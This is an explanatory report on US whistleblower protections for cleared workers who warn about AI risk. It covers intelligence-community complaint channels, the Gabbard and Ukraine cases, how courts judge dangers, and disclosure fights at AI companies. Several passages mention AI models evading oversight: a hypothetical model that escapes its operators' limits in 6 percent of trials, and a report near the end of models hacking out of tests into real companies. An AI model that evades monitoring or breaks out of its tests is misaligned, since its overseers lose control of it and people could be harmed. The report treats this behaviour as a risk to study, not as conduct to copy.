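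The Act covers three kinds of "urgent concern". The first is a serious problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity, but not a difference of opinion about policy. The second is a false statement to Congress about a material fact concerning an intelligence activity, or deliberately withholding such a fact from Congress. The third is a reprisal for reporting an urgent concern. In 2022 Congress removed the requirement that the concern involve classified information.

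A cleared worker takes her complaint to her agency's inspector general or to the one for the whole intelligence community. The inspector general has 14 calendar days to decide whether it appears credible. If it does, an agency's inspector general sends it to the agency head, and the intelligence community's sends it to the director of national intelligence. The agency head or director then has seven days to pass it to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with any comments, so a credible complaint should reach Congress within three weeks. It can take a week longer at the NSA and the Pentagon's three other intelligence agencies, because their inspectors general can receive complaints on behalf of the Pentagon's inspector general and have seven days to forward them.

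If the inspector general finds the complaint not credible, or passes on an inaccurate version, the worker can approach the committees herself. She must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of her complaint and notice that she intends to contact Congress. She must also get and follow the agency head's directions for doing so securely. The inspector general must tell her about each action within three days of taking it, and no court can review any of these steps.

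The statutes for individual agencies include a rule for complaints about the agency head. As DeVine describes it, an agency head with a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it through the director of national intelligence or, for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, the defense secretary. The statute for the intelligence community's inspector general has no equivalent rule, so a complaint about the director of national intelligence is still sent to the director.

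The director can also stop that inspector general from investigating if she decides this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. She must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

### Where a complaint can stall

The security guidance is justified because a worker inside a compartment may not know which members of Congress and aides are allowed to hear about it, or where she can safely store her papers. A researcher who took classified test results to the wrong office would commit the breach that the Act was written to prevent.

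The Act, however, sets no deadline for the agency head to provide the guidance, so the official whose conduct may be in question can take months to answer. The worker can't ask a judge to order an answer. If she goes ahead without one, she may lose her protection, because DeVine reads the anti-reprisal laws as excluding disclosures that don't follow the procedures for guarding secrets. She might also lose her clearance or face prosecution.

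She has one way to draw attention to a delay. Without waiting for guidance, she can tell any member or aide of the intelligence committees that she has filed a complaint, and when. She can't say what the complaint is about, but a senator who knows it exists can ask for it.

### The complaint against Tulsi Gabbard

In May 2025 someone in the intelligence community filed a top-secret complaint against Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It alleged that she had restricted access to a highly classified intelligence report for political reasons, and that her general counsel's office had failed to report a potential crime to the Justice Department. According to The New Republic's *Trump Team Locks Down Whistleblower Complaint Against Tulsi Gabbard*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, the report concerned an intercepted conversation in which two foreigners discussed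 Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law.

According to the inspector general's memo to lawmakers, which the Associated Press (2026) obtained, Tamara Johnson found in June 2025 that the allegation about Gabbard did not appear credible. Johnson, then the acting inspector general, was "unable to assess the apparent credibility" of the allegation about the general counsel's office. Her successor, Christopher Fox, wrote that he would probably have found that the matter was not an urgent concern.

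The complainant could still have gone to the committees after receiving security guidance, but did not receive it. The complaint reached Congress on February 2, 2026, more than eight months after it was filed. That day, the inspector general began showing it to the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the two intelligence committees). His staff delivered copies by hand. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the group had negotiated for six months to get it.

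Gabbard's office denied the allegations and denied withholding the complaint. It attributed the delay to a long legal review of the classified details and to the government shutdown in the autumn of 2025. The office said in a statement that Gabbard had acted "fully within her legal and statutory authority" (quoted in Nextgov, *Gabbard’s office denies wrongdoing amid scrutiny over whistleblower complaint*, 2026).

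Another reason Gabbard gave the inspector general was that her acting general counsel, Charles Newman, "had never informed" her that she still had to provide guidance. Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House committee, recount this from the inspector general's cover letter in a letter of their own (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

These explanations account for only part of the delay. The shutdown began in October, more than three months after Johnson's finding. Newman may well have failed to tell Gabbard about the requirement, but in that case the complainant's access to Congress depended on the general counsel's office, which was a target of the complaint. Salon (2026) argued in an opinion piece that Gabbard should have recused herself, and said she had refused several times to give guidance to the complainant's lawyer.

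The lawmakers received a heavily redacted copy of the complaint and asked for the intelligence report behind it. On February 13, Gabbard's office told congressional staff that it could not send an unredacted version because of executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep some communications from Congress. The Daily Beast reported that officials said the contents of the intelligence were false but would not elaborate. It also quoted a former NSA general counsel who said that presidents rarely use the privilege against the Gang of Eight.

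The complainant's lawyers, including Mark Zaid, threatened to sue if the guidance did not arrive. According to Warner and Himes, it had not arrived as of February 24. A lawsuit would have had to overcome the Act's ban on judicial review. There has been no public account of a suit or of a meeting between the complainant and the committees. Gabbard left office in June (Bolt, 2026, *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI*).

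The public can't tell whether the complaint had merit. One watchdog doubted its main allegation and another doubted that it belonged in the system, so Congress may have lost little by waiting. But the Act was meant to let the committees judge that for themselves, and for more than eight months they could not. An AI safety complaint could lose most of its value in that time, since an agency might deploy a model and replace it before any lawmaker read the warning.

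### The Ukraine complaint of 2019

The best-known complaint under the Act took about six weeks to reach Congress. In August 2019 an intelligence officer alleged that President Trump had used a phone call to press Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden and his son. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, found within 14 days that the complaint was credible and urgent, and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire.

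Maguire did not forward the complaint within seven days. He consulted the White House, whose lawyers said that executive privilege covered much of it, and his office asked the Justice Department for advice. The department replied that Maguire had no duty to forward it because the president was not a member of the intelligence community and his call was not an intelligence activity.

Atkinson then used a different provision, which requires the inspector general to notify the committees when he and the director can't resolve a disagreement. He told them in September that a complaint existed but did not disclose its contents. He also pointed out that earlier directors had forwarded even complaints that were not urgent. Maguire handed over the complaint on September 25, after the White House released a record of the call, and the House impeached Trump in December.

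| | Ukraine complaint | Gabbard complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The president | The director of national intelligence and her general counsel's office |
| Inspector general's finding | Credible and urgent | One allegation not credible, the other impossible to assess |
| Obstacle | Director did not forward it | Director did not provide security guidance |
| Time to reach lawmakers | About six weeks | More than eight months |

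The procedure had also missed its own deadlines in 2019. The complaint reached Congress because Atkinson told lawmakers it existed, the committees made the dispute public, and the White House stopped keeping the call secret. A complaint about a classified AI model would probably attract less public pressure, since few people would know the model existed.

Trump removed Atkinson in April 2020, saying he had lost confidence in him. In a 2026 statement, ODNI accused Atkinson of exceeding his authority, ignoring the Justice Department's guidance and relying on second-hand testimony. The whistleblower did rely largely on what other officials told him, but the White House's record of the call confirmed his central claim that Trump had asked for an investigation of Biden.

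In 2022 Congress gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide what counts as an urgent concern, so a director can no longer rely on a contrary legal opinion as Maguire did. This helps a worker whose inspector general takes her side, but, as Fox's memo suggests, an inspector general who reads the definition narrowly can keep her complaint out of the process. According to DeVine, however, Congress meant to give workers a way to tell the committees about wrongdoing whether or not anyone judged it urgent.

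### Attempts to repair the law

The Senate Intelligence Committee proposed substantial changes to the whistleblower rules in July 2025, when the complaint against Gabbard had been waiting for two months. The committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) describes a bill that would have sent urgent concerns to Congress without going through the agency head. An agency that revoked a whistleblower's clearance would have needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have done so even without the disclosure. The bill would also have removed the cap on damages. Knowingly exposing a whistleblower's identity would have counted as a reprisal, and the whistleblower could have sued.

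None of these changes appears to have become law. Congress passed that year's intelligence act in December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The intelligence division has sections on AI security and inactive clearances, but the bill's whistleblower title is missing from its contents.

In May 2026, after the Gabbard dispute, the Senate Intelligence Committee proposed a narrower change. Section 306 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would let a worker contact the intelligence committees without security guidance if the director had not provided it within seven days of her notice. The change would cover complaints to the inspectors general of the intelligence community and the CIA. It would not amend the separate statute for other agencies' inspectors general, so an NSA contractor who complained to the NSA's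 inspector general could still wait indefinitely for guidance.

If seven days passed without a reply, the worker would also have no instructions. She would be free to approach the committees but would have to work out for herself how to do so without mishandling classified material. She might reasonably ask the committees' security staff, who handle it every day.

Two other parts of the Senate bill would help indirectly. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), an intelligence agency that referred a current or former employee for prosecution would have to notify the committees, which might then notice if the employee had recently complained. The director would also have to report novel uses of AI before agencies deployed them, which would make it easier for the committees to understand a later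 warning about one of those systems.

The House committee's version, approved in July, would give the intelligence community's inspector general the law enforcement powers that other senior inspectors general have. Fox supports this, and Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) quotes him arguing that such powers could have "protected whistleblowers" in earlier eras of abuse. The powers would strengthen his investigations, but the lack of them did not cause the Gabbard complaint to stall.

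By December 8 the House had a text of the annual defense bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), that included an intelligence act for 2027. If the negotiators kept section 306, the seven-day limit could soon become law.

### The removal of inspectors general

Nearly every route in the table passes through an inspector general, so the system depends on how independent those officials are. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them by email, citing "changing priorities". They included Robert Storch at the Pentagon, whose office investigates reprisals against defense contractors' staff, and Teri Donaldson at the Energy Department.

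The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed reason for each removal, and he had given neither. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful. She declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, reasoning that Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

Other employees' remedies weakened in the same period. Trump also dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, which takes reprisal complaints from most civil servants. From April to October 2025, the Merit Systems Protection Board had too few members to decide their appeals.

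In the intelligence community, the dispute is over who staffs the inspector general's office. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which campaigns for whistleblowers, says that soon after the complaint against Gabbard arrived, she placed an adviser, Dennis Kirk, in the office to report directly to her. Johnson later lost her acting post, and Fox, a former aide to Gabbard, took over. The Foundation calls this an obvious conflict of interest. No public evidence shows that Kirk or Fox delayed the complaint, and Fox delivered it. But a worker can only judge the office from the outside, and she could reasonably worry about reporting to an inspector general who used to work for the person she is accusing.

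The offices remain open after the removals, with career investigators still staffing the hotlines, and a complaint about a routine contract violation may be handled much as before. But one that embarrasses the White House or a department's leaders is a greater test of an inspector general's independence, because he now knows that the president can dismiss him illegally and keep him out of office.

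### What the reprisal figures show

The best official audit of the intelligence watchdogs is a 2020 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. It covered six inspectors general, including those of the CIA, the NSA and the intelligence community as a whole. Over two years, the six offices received 5,794 complaints of all kinds and opened 960 investigations. By August 2019 they had closed 873 of these, taking an average of 113 days at the fastest office and 410 at the slowest. The other 87 had been open for an average of 589 days.

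These figures show that the offices do investigate, but the figures cover everything from timecard fraud to abuse of authority. They don't include how many complaints concerned a danger, or whether an agency fixed anything as a result.

Evidence on reprisal is bleaker and less complete. In 2018 The Daily Beast described an unpublished study by staff of the intelligence community's inspector general, who had reviewed 190 reprisal cases at six agencies. The agencies had found for the whistleblower in one case, which took 742 days. That rate is extremely low even compared with other federal reprisal claims, although it does not by itself prove that investigators are biased, because most federal employees who allege reprisal lose and some of their claims are weak. The study also predates much of the current law, including the 2018 protection for contractors.

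The military and nuclear systems have also been slow to act on retaliation. In 2015, the GAO found that the Pentagon took an average of 526 days to investigate reprisals against service members, nearly three times its own limit of 180. In 2016, it found that the Energy Department had issued only two violation notices to contractors for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. The GAO concluded that the department had seldom used its power to punish contractors, although the low number could also mean that they rarely retaliated.

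Such counts omit people who never complained. If complaints fell after 2025, it could mean that agencies were treating dissenters better or that staff had stopped trusting the watchdogs. The counts also omit classified outcomes, which may include successes, such as an inspector general quietly persuading an agency to withdraw a faulty system. Based on these figures, a worker who suffers a reprisal should expect a long wait and probably a loss, but nobody outside the system knows how often her original warning would be heeded.

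### Two warnings about secret technology

Individual cases that became public offer some guidance on whether these channels have worked. In 2002 three retired NSA officials and a congressional aide complained to the Pentagon's inspector general that the NSA had rejected a cheap program for sorting intercepted data, ThinThread, in favor of an expensive one, Trailblazer. Thomas Drake, who still worked at the NSA, was an important source for the investigators. Their report, finished in December 2004, largely supported the complaint. The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006 after spending more than a billion dollars.

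The inspector general had therefore taken a technical complaint about secret software seriously and reached a conclusion that the agency disliked. But he took more than two years, and the public saw only a heavily redacted version of the report, in 2011. In 2007, FBI agents searching for the source of a different leak raided the homes of all four complainants and of Drake. Prosecutors never charged the four. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that his colleagues had improperly revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department.

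In the second case, John Reidy, a contractor who worked on CIA operations in Iran, began warning around 2008 that the agency's system for communicating secretly with its informants was insecure. He took his concerns to his managers and then to the CIA's inspector general. He lost his job in 2011. His managers cited a conflict of interest, but he called the dismissal retaliation. Yahoo News reported in 2018 that Iran and China had penetrated the system around that time, and that dozens of informants had died as a result.

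Much of what is known about Reidy's warnings comes from his own appeal, and better handling of them might not have saved everyone. Still, his position was close to the invented researcher's. He was a contractor who used the official channels to report a technical weakness in a secret system to people who had already decided to rely on it. Today she would have the statutory protection he lacked as an intelligence contractor, but it concerns her job and clearance and would not oblige the agency to fix the model.

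## Would a warning about AI risk count as a protected disclosure?

Cleared workers who report to the right official are protected only if the content of the report also qualifies. The laws that cover them list the kinds of wrongdoing and danger they may report. None of these lists mentions AI, although some newer laws for commercial developers do. Investigators and judges would have to decide whether a warning about an AI model fits categories that mostly date from 1978.

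### What the report must show

The Whistleblower Protection Act, which covers most civil servants, protects information that an employee reasonably believes shows a violation of a law, rule or regulation, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority, serious waste of public money, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The list for contractors' employees is almost the same, according to *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, but mismanagement and abuse of authority count only if they concern a federal contract or grant, a condition that does not apply to dangers to public health or safety.

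Some of these terms are narrower than they sound. Gross mismanagement is a management decision that creates a substantial risk of serious harm to the agency's ability to do its job. If the decision was a lawful policy choice, the employee must also show that it was a mistake beyond reasonable debate. The contractor statutes define abuse of authority as an arbitrary use of power inconsistent with the agency's mission or the contract. Waiving a safety test because a friend ran the company would fit that definition, but waiving it because the Army needed the model quickly probably would not.

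The 2014 statute that protects the jobs of intelligence staff, as DeVine quotes it, requires only "mismanagement" rather than "gross" mismanagement. In principle, an urgent concern could include a serious fault in a model used for intelligence work, even if nobody broke a rule. But the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy.

### How judges assess a danger

The leading case on disclosures of danger arose over the budget of the United States Park Police. In 2003 its chief, Teresa Chambers, told a newspaper reporter and a congressional aide that the force had too few officers to keep the public safe. The Interior Department put her on leave within days of the newspaper article and fired her in July 2004. The Merit Systems Protection Board upheld the dismissal because it considered her remarks a policy disagreement "over which reasonable minds might differ", and therefore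 unprotected.

The Federal Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), holding that the Board had wrongly applied the test for gross mismanagement to a warning about a danger. Congress listed gross mismanagement and danger separately, so the law can protect a warning even if the danger results from a lawful policy that sensible people support.

The judges then said the Board should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen, and how bad it would be. Likelihood and timing help determine whether a danger is specific, and severity helps determine whether it is substantial. The law does not protect a warning if harm could occur only under "speculative or improbable conditions". In the court's examples, taken from a 1978 Senate report, an environmental official's general complaint that her agency does too little for the environment would not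 qualify, but a nuclear engineer's allegation that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would.

Two years later, in *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the same court applied these factors. Chambers had said that accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four. The court protected that statement because it identified a serious harm that had already happened and gave its cause. It did not protect her remark that she had asked for $8 million more, because the figure alone did not describe a danger. In January 2011 the Merit Systems Protection Board ordered the department to cancel her removal, by which time she had been out of the job for more than six years (*Chambers v. Department of the Interior*, 2011). The Washington Post reported that her lawyers expected about $2 million in back pay and legal fees.

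The 2010 ruling also shows how judges assess reasonable belief. They ask whether a neutral observer who knew what the employee knew, or could easily have found out, could reasonably reach her conclusion. Chambers's expertise counted in her favor, and an AI researcher's training should help in the same way. The observer only has to be able to agree, so the researcher does not fail the test merely because other experts read her results differently. Secrecy might even help her a little, because if engineers in another compartment had already fixed the fault, she could not easily have found out.

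Of the older cases the court cited, *Braga v. Department of the Army* (1992) is the closest to AI testing. The Board protected a body armor designer who warned that real mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design against, so soldiers who relied on the armor might die. His warning did not depend on anyone having broken a rule. He had found a gap between the conditions the Army planned for and those soldiers would face, and the invented researcher has found a similar gap between her model's behavior in tests and in use. The case also shows that a danger to soldiers can count as a danger to public safety. It is less clear whether a danger to foreign civilians would.

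### Danger or disagreement

The hypothetical researcher's managers read her results and deployed the model anyway, so they would probably call her complaint a policy disagreement. Under *Chambers*, that would not by itself defeat her claim if her report also describes a danger. In 2012 Congress wrote a similar rule into the Whistleblower Protection Act, under which a communication about a lawful policy decision counts as a disclosure only if the employee reasonably believes it shows one of the listed wrongs or dangers.

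The definition of an urgent concern has no such exception. An intelligence inspector general could accept that the model had a serious fault and still conclude that tolerating it was a policy decision.

There is a good argument for some limit on protection. The Federal Circuit acknowledged in 2008 that a critic could describe almost any decision about a police budget as a risk to public safety. Similarly, every AI model fails sometimes, so a tester who wanted a stricter threshold can always say that the agency accepted a danger. If the law protected every such complaint, employees could keep contesting lawful decisions, even though elected officials and their appointees, not testers, answer to the public for them. A manager who dismissed an incompetent tester might also have to prove that he was not retaliating.

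But protecting employees from reprisal does not reopen the decision they criticized. Chambers got her job back, but the ruling did not require the department to hire more officers. The argument is stronger against treating every disagreement as an urgent concern, because each urgent concern takes up the time of an inspector general, an agency head and two congressional committees.

### Sensitive but unclassified information

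Agencies also restrict a great deal of unclassified information. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) planned to take marshals off some overnight flights to save on hotel costs. The agency had warned marshals of a possible hijacking plot only days earlier. MacLean complained to a supervisor and an inspector general's office without success, then told a reporter. The TSA dropped the plan after members of Congress objected. In 2006 it fired him for revealing "sensitive security information".

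The Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect a public disclosure that is "specifically prohibited by law" or that reveals information classified under an executive order. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that "law" here does not include regulations, noting that Congress had used the longer phrase "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same section. The TSA's secrecy rule was a regulation, so it could not remove MacLean's protection. An employee can therefore report the breach of an agency rule, and the agency cannot remove her protection by writing a rule against the disclosure.

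So an agency cannot remove the protection of a civil servant who tests AI just by marking an unclassified result "sensitive". A company's confidential data may be different, because a statute, the Trade Secrets Act, forbids federal employees to reveal it without authority. The ruling would not help the invented researcher take her results to the press, because an executive order makes them secret, and the law for contractors' employees does not protect disclosures to reporters anyway.

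### Do intelligence agencies follow these cases?

*Chambers* and *MacLean* interpret a law that excludes intelligence staff. No public ruling or policy appears to require the intelligence agencies' inspectors general to follow either case. They may well follow *Chambers*, since their own rules protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" and the Federal Circuit has interpreted those words. But if an inspector general decided that only an immediate danger counted, an intelligence worker could not challenge that decision in court.

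A researcher on an ordinary defense contract is better placed, because she can eventually sue. Judges have drawn on civil-service cases to interpret the contractor statutes, so *Chambers* would probably influence her case, although it would not bind every court.

### Rules for national security AI

A complaint about a broken rule avoids most of these difficulties. An investigator does not have to estimate how likely the harm is or how soon it will come, and a manager cannot easily call the breach a difference of opinion. An employee's protection therefore depends partly on how many specific safety rules exist, and the US government has recently removed some.

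President Joe Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and an accompanying framework set rules of this kind. The framework banned some uses of AI. For "high-impact" uses, it required agencies to assess the risks, test the system under realistic conditions and monitor it in service. On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), President Trump rescinded the memorandum "and associated guidance", presumably including the framework. He told officials to issue a new governance policy within 90 days, by early September, but none appears to be public.

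Some of the replacement rules may be secret. The new memorandum calls for a classified annex and for testing methods at "appropriate classification levels". A worker without access to those documents could not tell whether her managers had broken the rules in them.

The memorandum's public text requires agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a model that evades its operators' limits arguably falls short. But the text specifies no failure rate or required test, so managers could say that extra monitoring made the model controllable enough. Falling short also might not count as violating a "rule", although the Justice Department concluded in 2000 that a presidential directive can have the same legal effect as an executive order.

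Commentators disagree about the administration's direction. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious stance in both the memorandum and the executive order on AI security issued the same week. The memorandum matters to a whistleblower mainly if it creates duties specific enough for someone to break, and it creates few.

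The military has a more specific rule for weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in weapon systems*. It requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. They must review an approved weapon again if changes to its algorithms take it outside the original approval. An employee who saw engineers put a new model into an autonomous armed drone without that review could report a clear breach. The directive would not cover a model that only sorts intelligence reports, and people disagree about which weapons it covers. According to Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The June memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, so its requirements may change.

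Congress may put firmer rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a defense bill that a Senate committee approved in June. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise the systems it covers, intervene and shut them down. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If it became law, the researcher could present her finding as evidence that a system did not meet a statutory requirement, and earlier entries in the repository might help her show that harm was likely. However, the Pentagon office that would check the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, so a required test might be done poorly.

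Employees who believe that an agency is using AI to spy illegally on Americans can already cite statutes and the Constitution, but those who fear that people will lose control of AI have much less to cite.

### Four statements by the researcher

No tribunal appears to have decided whether a warning about a misbehaving AI model qualifies, so the table gives predictions. The last column assumes that the model serves an intelligence activity.

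| Statement | Category | Ordinary defense contract | Urgent concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My manager recorded failed tests as passes in his report to the agency." | Violation of law | Very likely protected | Very likely qualifies |
| "The company skipped a required evaluation." | Violation of a rule | Likely protected if the rule was binding | Likely qualifies if the lapse was serious |
| "The model evaded oversight in 6 percent of trials that resembled ordinary use." | Danger | Probably protected if she explains the harm | Uncertain |
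| "Systems of this kind may cause a catastrophe within years." | Danger | Probably not protected | Probably does not qualify |

Knowingly giving a federal agency false test results can be a crime. An investigator can compare the manager's report with the computer logs, and the researcher doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

Whether her complaint about the skipped evaluation is protected depends on who required the evaluation. A regulation or a Pentagon directive would probably be enough. A promise in the company's own safety policy would not, so she would have to argue that skipping the evaluation was gross mismanagement or created a danger. The date of the skipped test could matter too. After June 2026, an employee could still report that an agency had skipped a test while the 2024 framework required it, but could not use that framework to object to a test skipped later.

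The 6 percent figure gives an investigator some evidence of likelihood, and a planned deployment date would show that the danger was near. But the figure is a rate of evasion, not of harm. Chambers said that accidents had increased, not just that officers were missing from the parkway. The researcher would likewise need to explain what could happen when the model exceeded its limits, which might be a wasted shipment if it drafts supply lists or deaths if it selects targets for drones.

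The warning of catastrophe describes the worst outcome but has the weakest claim to protection, because severity does not make up for low likelihood or distant timing. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a million people at one in a thousand. The expected number of deaths (the probability multiplied by the number killed) is 1,000. For a military vehicle with an even chance of killing ten people, it is five. The catastrophe is far worse by this measure, but under *Chambers* the warning about the vehicle is much more likely to qualify for protection.

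The courts require more than severity because otherwise anyone could gain protection by predicting a terrible enough disaster. But the most persuasive evidence in *Chambers* was that accidents had already happened, and it isn't safe to wait for that kind of evidence when the risk is a catastrophe.

The researcher would do better to report the 6 percent result and describe catastrophe as one possible consequence. That would leave out much of her argument if she thinks the agency should not build such systems at all. She could make the general prediction in public without revealing a secret, but if her employer fired her for it, whistleblower law probably would not protect her.

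## What have the disclosure fights inside AI companies shown?

Researchers at commercial AI companies have publicly predicted catastrophe many times since 2024, and no prosecutor appears to have charged any of them. Their employers relied on contracts, dismissals and control over shares. The disputes led to new company policies and some new law. But most of the dissenters who brought about change had gone to the press or the public, and American law still protects hardly anyone in the private sector who does that.

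### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17, 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had left in April without signing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million.

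Sam Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published internal documents, including company papers from 2023 that carried his signature and gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. His signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause, but the papers made the clause hard to dismiss as a clerical slip. OpenAI had given some departing employees only seven days to sign. On May 23 the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from their promise not to criticize it, unless the promise was mutual.

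The public learned about a contract but nothing about any model. Kokotajlo had been ready to lose the money, and the company backed down within a week of the first article. It could act that quickly because it had written the terms itself and needed nobody's permission to drop them.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner that April. He worked on the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The Information, which broke the story, reported that the company accused him of leaking.

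Aschenbrenner gave his own account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its most important technical secrets. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to some board members, and the company gave him a formal warning. It later fired him for sharing a document about safety preparations with three outside researchers. He said that he had checked the document for sensitive material and that sharing such drafts was normal. The company objected that the document mentioned a planning date for artificial general intelligence. He said OpenAI told him that the security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again.

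OpenAI said the concerns Aschenbrenner raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system early in 2023, and that OpenAI had told its staff and board but not the public. The company replied that it had dealt with the incident before he joined.

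The report makes his worry about security look reasonable, but it doesn't show why he lost his job. Both sides agree that he shared a document with outsiders, but no court has examined whether that was the real reason. He later published a long essay on the future of AI and started an investment fund, so the dismissal did not end his career or silence him.

### The Right to Warn letter and the securities complaint

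On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

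The open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics by withholding vested equity. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization. They would let current and former staff discuss risks publicly as long as trade secrets stayed protected. If those channels failed, they would not retaliate against someone who published confidential information about a risk.

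No leading developer appears to have accepted the last request in full. Accepting it would mean tolerating some leaks, and a manager could fairly object that the employee alone would judge whether the other channels had failed.

In July The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI. They alleged that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to government whistleblower rewards and get its consent before giving information to federal authorities. A commission rule forbids companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations. OpenAI answered that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

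The regulator has announced no penalty, but the whistleblowers also sent the complaint to Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican with a long record of writing whistleblower laws. He questioned Altman about the agreements and introduced a federal bill the following May.

### Testimony, a disputed firing and a resignation

Two disclosures came through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In April 2025, twelve former employees filed a brief opposing the company's plan to end its nonprofit parent's control. In May, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control and attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The brief may have helped, but the attorneys general, unlike the former employees, had the power to block the plan.

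In October 2025 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in the same case about a 52-page memo he had sent to the independent directors in 2023. The memo accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. The directors removed Altman that November and reinstated him within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. A law firm hired by the company later concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Sutskever left in May 2024. In March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey that described the documents he sent. His testimony added his own account under oath, which a civil court can compel.

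In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that her coworkers will draw their own conclusions about why she was fired. Although they campaign for stronger laws, the case does show why the burden of proof matters so much, since an employer can nearly always offer another reason for a firing.

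The warning with the largest audience came in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on social media that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

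Coxon revealed no confidential test result. Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic made his warning harder to ignore. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." He also cited recent cases, which the developers had already disclosed, in which models had hacked out of tests and into real companies. Many of Coxon's colleagues shared his concern, since more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

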